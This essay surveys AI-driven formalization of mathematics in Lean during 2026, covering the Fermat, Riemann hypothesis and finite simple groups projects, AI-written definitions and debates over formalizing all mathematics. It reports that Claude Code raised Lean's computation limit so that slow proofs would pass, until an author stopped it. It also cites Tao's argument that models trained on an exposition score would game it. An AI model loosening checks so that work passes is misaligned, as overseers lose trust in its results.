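In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive integers when n > 2. Buzzard had a five-year grant of £1 million to formalize a proof, and had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The researchers then moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform developed by Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. It keeps a graph of all the theorem statements, from which an agent can choose what to prove next. It also stores statements separately from proofs, which makes compiling faster, and describes each statement in English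 so that agents can find and reuse it.

Dozens of agents working in parallel then finished the proof in 11 days. It has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 theorems. The agents produced about six billion tokens (the word fragments a language model writes), or about 460 per line of code. Anthropic does not give the cost in dollars, and Buzzard wondered whether it had spent more than his grant.

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, and no mathematics. They also commented on priorities, saying for example that one theorem should be "done soon". But the agents had a published exposition of the proof to follow, and they adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier one.

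The agents also wrote the intermediate statements, so they faced the same danger as IEANTN. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. Every statement eventually needed a proof, so a false one could delay the work but could not end up in the finished theorem.

In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard reports that he compiled the code and ran Comparator on it, which it passed. Compiling it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, on a machine with 96 processor cores. He was already 99.9 percent sure of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he thinks mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about it from the result. He considers the result important because it shows that software can now formalize thousands of pages of difficult literature from start to finish. He expects this to make refereeing easier and to expose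 papers that rely on results "known to the experts" but never properly written down.

But the finished code does not translate every cited paper faithfully. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) had AI agents compare selected parts of the code with the sources. Some intermediate theorems covered only the special curves that the proof needs, and others used different definitions. None of the differences he investigated revealed a mathematical error, but they mean a reader can't assume that Lean has checked each cited result in full.

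A project on this scale needs a lot of computing, but smaller ones may not. Anthropic researchers also formalized Vinogradov's theorem on sums of three primes in three days, using three personal subscriptions.

### Proofs that arrive in Lean

All of these projects translated mathematics that people had already written. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which limits how long waves can stay sharply focused. Yang Liang (2026), writing for the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that the models produced the proof on 18 October and that a Lean version was ready the next day. Specialists would need longer than that to referee a major new proof. OpenAI released both the proof and the Lean version. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data" that experts still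 have to turn into understanding.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean and has no readable version. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Claude's attempts to write one ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge decided not to share. He had worked towards the result with Claude through many rounds, and his expertise played a major part.

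Someone still had to check that the code proved the Riemann hypothesis. Confirming the formal statement was unusually easy, because Mathlib already contained a version of it that experts had vetted. In August, Tao (2026) had announced in *Palomar* a public registry of Lean-verified results to help readers with such checks.

Volunteers did the rest in about a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. An independent checker checked the whole proof in just under 28 minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified on 21 November that both the statement and the proof were correct. Two of the checkers the communities used have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable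 to accept a false proof.

The result also changes the first column of Tao's spreadsheet. The Riemann hypothesis excludes zeros from everywhere to the right of the critical line, rather than only from a thin strip, as a zero-free region like Mossinghoff and Trudgian's does. This gives much stronger bounds on ψ and θ for very large x, and the estimates that depend on them now need updating.

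## The gaps in Mathlib and what a checked proof still lacks

Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, many theorems are hard even to state in Lean, because Mathlib lacks the definitions they use. The PFR volunteers, for example, had to define Shannon entropy before they could state anything about it.

A definition is not much use without basic lemmas about it. If a library defined the logarithm but lacked the rule log(xy) = log x + log y, every project that used logarithms would first have to prove that rule and a dozen similar ones. Formalizers use a programming term, API, for the basic lemmas that let people use an object without going back to its definition.

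### What Mathlib covers

*Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) puts Mathlib at about 2.5 million lines, written by hundreds of mathematicians over seven years. It covers undergraduate mathematics well, and in 2024 Tao hoped it would reach graduate level. At the end of that year, Topaz (2024) wrote in *What formalized mathematics is all about* that Mathlib was not yet at research level. It could already define some objects that researchers study, such as absolute Galois groups, which describe the symmetries among solutions of polynomial equations.

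When Mathlib lacks a field, formalizing the background can take far more work than formalizing the new theorem. In May 2026 OpenAI disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The new argument is short, but it relies on class field theory, a large part of algebraic number theory that Mathlib did not contain. According to Asher, a formalization that assumed two results from class field theory took about 33,000 lines, while one that assumed nothing beyond Lean's axioms took 1.2 million.

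AI agents can now fill some gaps while writing a proof. One of the problems in *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics, is Bézout's theorem, which says that two plane curves of degrees m and n meet in mn points when counted suitably. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, added 1,740 lines to prove it, including background algebra that a more basic setup had left unfinished. On the twenty problems that only Claude Code solved, its median cost was $56. Other benchmarks avoid the gaps. The Lean project's public leaderboard mostly uses problems that existing Mathlib definitions can express, so a high score there is weak evidence of how well an AI would do in fields that Mathlib lacks.

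### Four levels of proof

Code that fills a gap in one project doesn't automatically help the next. In his May 2026 slides on IEANTN, Tao sorted proofs into four levels.

| Level | Priorities | Tao's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | Reuse, easy maintenance, broad applicability and a consistent style | Mathlib, Bourbaki's textbooks |
| Publication | A specific application, with careful curation | Published papers, the prime number theorem project that hosts IEANTN |
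| Prototype | Fast development | IEANTN, lecture notes |
| Bare proof | Showing that a theorem is true or that someone can formalize it | None |

Upstreaming, the transfer of code into a more carefully curated library, is possible from the middle two levels but difficult from a bare proof.

Many of IEANTN's results are unsuitable for Mathlib, however well they are written. A bound with the constant 5.9651 × 10⁻⁷ is useful only until somebody improves it, whereas Mathlib needs theorems that many later projects will use. IEANTN has added Chebyshev's theorems to Mathlib. They bound θ(x) between two fixed multiples of x, and the number of primes up to x between two fixed multiples of x/log x. The project also plans to add Mertens' theorems, on sums over primes, and a formula for comparing sums with integrals.

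IEANTN also runs into Mathlib's own gaps. Number theorists like to write a sum over primes as an integral, for example

$$\theta(x) = \int_1^x \log t \, d\pi(t),$$

where π(t) is the number of primes up to t. The integral picks up log p each time π jumps at a prime p, and one can then use the ordinary rules of calculus on it. This is a Riemann–Stieltjes integral. In May 2026 formalizers were still working on the theory of such integrals, and Tao said it would help his project a lot.

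### "Merely true"

Tao made a simpler distinction in his Stanford keynote, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, according to a transcript posted anonymously on 4 May 2026. He used the phrase "merely true" for formalization whose only goal is to verify a theorem, however ugly the code, and he thought AI was already suitable for that. If the code also has to be readable, reusable and consistent with other people's work, he would give AI only narrow tasks and leave the planning to humans. Developers had trained their agents mostly to produce code that compiles. An agent might repeatedly prove much the same fact where a person would write one general lemma, or divide up a theorem in a way that doesn't fit the project it is supposed to join.

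Tao doubted that people would tidy up a messy AI-written formalization later, a problem he called the incentive gap. His example was the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Suppose an AI system turned the whole literature into a million lines of Lean with no explanation or structure. Mathematicians would learn only that the classification is true. But credit in mathematics goes mostly to whoever is first, so few volunteers would then spend years on a well-organized version, and those who did would be tempted to copy pieces of the messy one.

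Less than six months later, the formalization existed. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. The formalization was more informative than Tao's hypothetical version because it exposed a problem in a published argument for one major step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that they proved the theorem by another route.

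So far, people have sometimes continued formalizing a result after AI finished first. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, recall that Math Inc. formalized Maryna Viazovska's theorems on packing spheres in higher dimensions while a team of volunteers was already working on them. The volunteers continued with the eight-dimensional case. They found that cleaning up the AI's code was more trouble than it was worth, so they discarded it and did the job properly, with a lot of help from AI. Hariharan (2026), in *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, uses the sphere-packing project as his example of "canonising" a proof that software has already verified. Buzzard is likewise continuing with his own, more modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But both projects were under way before the AI finished. Tao's worry applies more to projects that nobody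 has started, which are hard to count.

### One good definition in 62

Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, examined closely what is wrong with AI-written Lean. They chose Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, from algebraic geometry. A sheaf F attaches data, such as functions, to each open region of a space X. Its cohomology groups, H¹, H² and so on, measure the obstacles to fitting local data together over the whole space. The theorem says that these obstacles stop at the dimension of the space:

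$$H^n(X, F) = 0 \quad \text{for all } n > \dim X.$$

Here F is any sheaf of abelian groups, and X is Noetherian, meaning that no sequence of closed sets in it can shrink forever. Mathlib had a definition of sheaf cohomology but no API for it.

The authors wrote the theorem's statement by hand, using only Mathlib's definitions so that the agent couldn't make it trivial by inventing its own. They gave Claude Code a textbook proof to follow. On 4 April 2026, after nine days, it had a complete proof of about 5,000 lines with no `sorry`. Earlier, it had raised Lean's limit on computation to try to get slow proofs accepted, at one point to 64 times the default, until one author told it to stop. Restoring the limit brought the number of `sorry`s back up from 3 to 24. The agent recovered partly by splitting long proofs into named lemmas.

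One author, an expert on Mathlib, then spent a week reviewing the code as a contribution to a library. The proof had the right overall structure, which the authors call remarkable. But only one of the agent's 62 definitions was good. It described how a closed set sits inside a space, which Mathlib had only for open sets. Of the others, one only named the statement that n is less than the dimension of X. Another defined finitely generated subsheaves for abelian groups alone, though the idea also makes sense for rings. Anyone who needs the general version will have to define it again and transfer every lemma, which can be harder than starting from scratch.

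Even a harmless-looking definition causes trouble, because Lean's automated routines depend on how a statement is written. Take three numbers greater than 1 again, and suppose someone has given that property a name:

```lean
import Mathlib

def ExceedsOne (a : ℝ) : Prop := 1 < a

example (a b c : ℝ) (ha : ExceedsOne a) (hb : ExceedsOne b)
    (hc : ExceedsOne c) : 3 ≤ a + b + c := by
  unfold ExceedsOne at ha hb hc
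  linarith
```

Without the `unfold` line the proof fails, because `linarith` doesn't expand the definition of `ExceedsOne` to find the inequality. Every later proof that uses `ExceedsOne` in this kind of argument needs the same extra step.

The agent's lemmas were also often too narrow. In several places it set out to prove x = y but proved only "if x = 0 then y = 0", because that was enough for the next step.

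Claude and a second agent, Codex, spent about two weeks working through a checklist based on the review. They fixed the file names and made every generalization the reviewer had asked for, but found hardly any others on their own. The definitions did not noticeably improve. The new API for cohomology ran to almost 800 lines because the agents added a lemma whenever a later proof needed one. A human designer would have looked for a few general properties instead. The agents did better with dimension, a simpler concept. Ilin and Nugent conclude that agents handle requests well when it is clear what counts as finished, and struggle when they have to judge what future users will need.

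This case covers one theorem, one reviewer and the models of spring 2026. Stronger models may choose better definitions, but Asher found the same narrowness in the Fermat proof in August. Ilin and Nugent allow that such code could be useful in a repository for AI agents, which can search thousands of narrow lemmas for the right one. Both later contributed to Axiom's classification project.

### Ten billion lines

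In autumn 2026, people argued publicly over whether to formalize everything now, while AI still writes code like this. On 28 September Asher endorsed mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman's plan for a Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which Lichtman compares to the Human Genome Project. Lichtman estimates that formalizing all known mathematics would take about ten billion lines of Lean, or 4,000 times the size of Mathlib.

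Asher argues that machines will soon produce more mathematics than people can read, and that they can build only on what someone has formalized. Each large project now formalizes its own background in a form that doesn't fit the others, so the same work is repeated. He wants one public library, independent of any company, that defines each concept once and links each formal statement to its informal source. Lean would also have to handle much larger projects. The Fermat proof takes about five and a half hours to compile on a 96-core machine, and at that rate ten billion lines would take nearly six months.

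Avigad and colleagues, seven prominent members of the Lean community, responded to calls of this kind on 16 October. They would also like to see almost all of mathematics formalized, but they fear a rush. They think a formal proof that nobody uses is worth little. Nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so the value of formalizing it lies in what people can do with the code, and they expect people to do little with it. Buzzard, one of the seven, had sounded more hopeful in Anthropic's announcement, where he said such code was "now robust enough to be built upon". They concede that the Lean proof mattered more for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, because the written proof was mostly incomprehensible. Still, they think a bad formalization of known results is worse than none, because it could waste millions of dollars and discourage good research for decades.

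According to Alonso's (2026) summary in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, the seven think that formalizing most of mathematics could take three years or less. They want more contributions to Mathlib, roadmaps for each field, a non-profit platform that leaves mathematicians in control of the tools, and resources for two AI projects. One is Tau Ceti, a library that AI writes and other AIs try to find fault with. The other is Formal Frontier, whose agents turn texts into formal libraries and had published 41 of them. The seven also want new code to build on human-managed libraries and go through public review, and they oppose accepting bad code on the understanding that someone will fix it later.

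Both sides want a shared library without duplication and think it could be built soon, but they disagree about how much harm a bad first version would do. Bad code need not do lasting harm, because people can throw it away, as the sphere-packing team did, and AI keeps making replacements easier to write. The case for waiting is therefore strongest if Tao is right about the incentive gap and a bad version discourages people from writing a good one.

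On 4 November, Axiom released a test of this, a formalization of the Stacks Project, which is a 7,500-page online reference for algebraic geometry. The formalization has 16 million lines, and each Lean declaration links back to the passage it comes from. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents it as a library built for reuse, in a field where Lean had lacked the necessary background. Outsiders' attempts to build on it will show whether it is reusable. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from an October meeting of 32 mathematicians, recommends that subject experts guide the construction of reusable formal libraries.

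### Proof indigestion

Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Mathlib, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026) that people understand mathematics better by formalizing it, and that the code they write expresses this understanding. If he is right, an author who leaves the formalizing to an agent gets the proof checked but misses the understanding gained by doing it.

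At Stanford, Tao divided solving a problem into generation, verification and digestion. Generation is finding a complete proof, verification is making sure it has no errors, and digestion is working out its main ideas, how they connect to earlier work, how someone might have thought of them, and what questions they open up. Until about a year earlier, all three had been hard, and anyone who spent months finding a proof usually understood it by the end. AI had since made generation and verification much faster, while digestion "has not budged". As a practical test of whether a problem is really solved, he suggested checking whether someone can give a talk on the proof and take questions.

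His evidence came from a website that lists about a thousand problems posed by Erdős. Its list of AI contributions awaiting assessment had grown from one or two entries to about 20. In a typical entry, the submitter said that GPT-5 had solved the problem and that the draft had passed several AI checks, but that they had no time to verify it. Even correct proofs were frustrating to read. One ten-page proof by Liam Price and GPT included a key lemma that was exactly Mertens's theorem, without naming it. A human author would have cited the theorem and moved on, but without the name, a reader might mistake a standard fact for the main idea of the proof.

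Twenty proofs is a small backlog, and many of them were waiting for verification, which Lean can provide. Tao agreed that the site could require a Lean proof with each submission, but he expected a flood of verified proofs to follow, which people would still have to digest. Events in the autumn supported him. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 papers at once. Calegari (2026) says in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* that they contain "some tremendous ideas" but are atrociously written, and that some are wrong. The unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

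Part of the problem is how mathematicians assign credit. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, points out that someone who polishes another person's discovery gets less credit than the discoverer, even if they understand it better. Mathematicians therefore have less incentive to spend weeks on a messy AI proof, though Cohn expects the norms to change.

An audience member at Stanford asked whether developers could use human feedback to train AI to digest proofs. Tao said no. Training needs a score, such as a rating for whether a paper cites the right sources and stresses the right steps, and a model trained hard enough on that score will find ways to raise it without explaining anything. The resulting papers might look helpful while misleading their readers. The importance of a proof also sometimes becomes clear only years later, when someone connects it to another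 field, and no score available at the time could have captured that. This is a good argument against relying on such a score, but it doesn't rule out using AI to help someone understand a proof. Tao acknowledged that asking a second model to improve the exposition "helps a little".

Tao had refined the scheme by July 2026, when he lectured at the International Congress of Mathematicians. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay based on the lecture, describes five stages. It keeps generation and verification, followed by exposition, acceptance by the community and canonicalization. He now expected AI to become considerably better at exposition if its other abilities kept growing, but he saw a danger in too much polish. Human authors leave traces of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. Tao learned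 to follow Jean Bourgain's way of thinking by struggling through his difficult papers.

In canonicalization, mathematicians find a result's natural level of generality and its best proof, and the result becomes part of the textbooks. Tao considers this the slowest and most valuable stage, and the least open to AI. He adds that today's models depend on it because they learned from theories mathematicians had already organized this way. He also expected queues at every stage, including verification, which he had described in the spring as speeding up.

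By October Tao was questioning the focus on solving problems, as he and other Fields medalists had in their declaration. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) argues that counting solved problems was a fair measure of progress when proofs were scarce but is now misleading. In his note on the talk, he says he wants AI to support the mathematical community and the understanding it produces. But he also told a Harvard audience in November that the future was "quite bright", according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*. Calegari would start with what mathematicians control: whom they hire, what they publish and how they train students.
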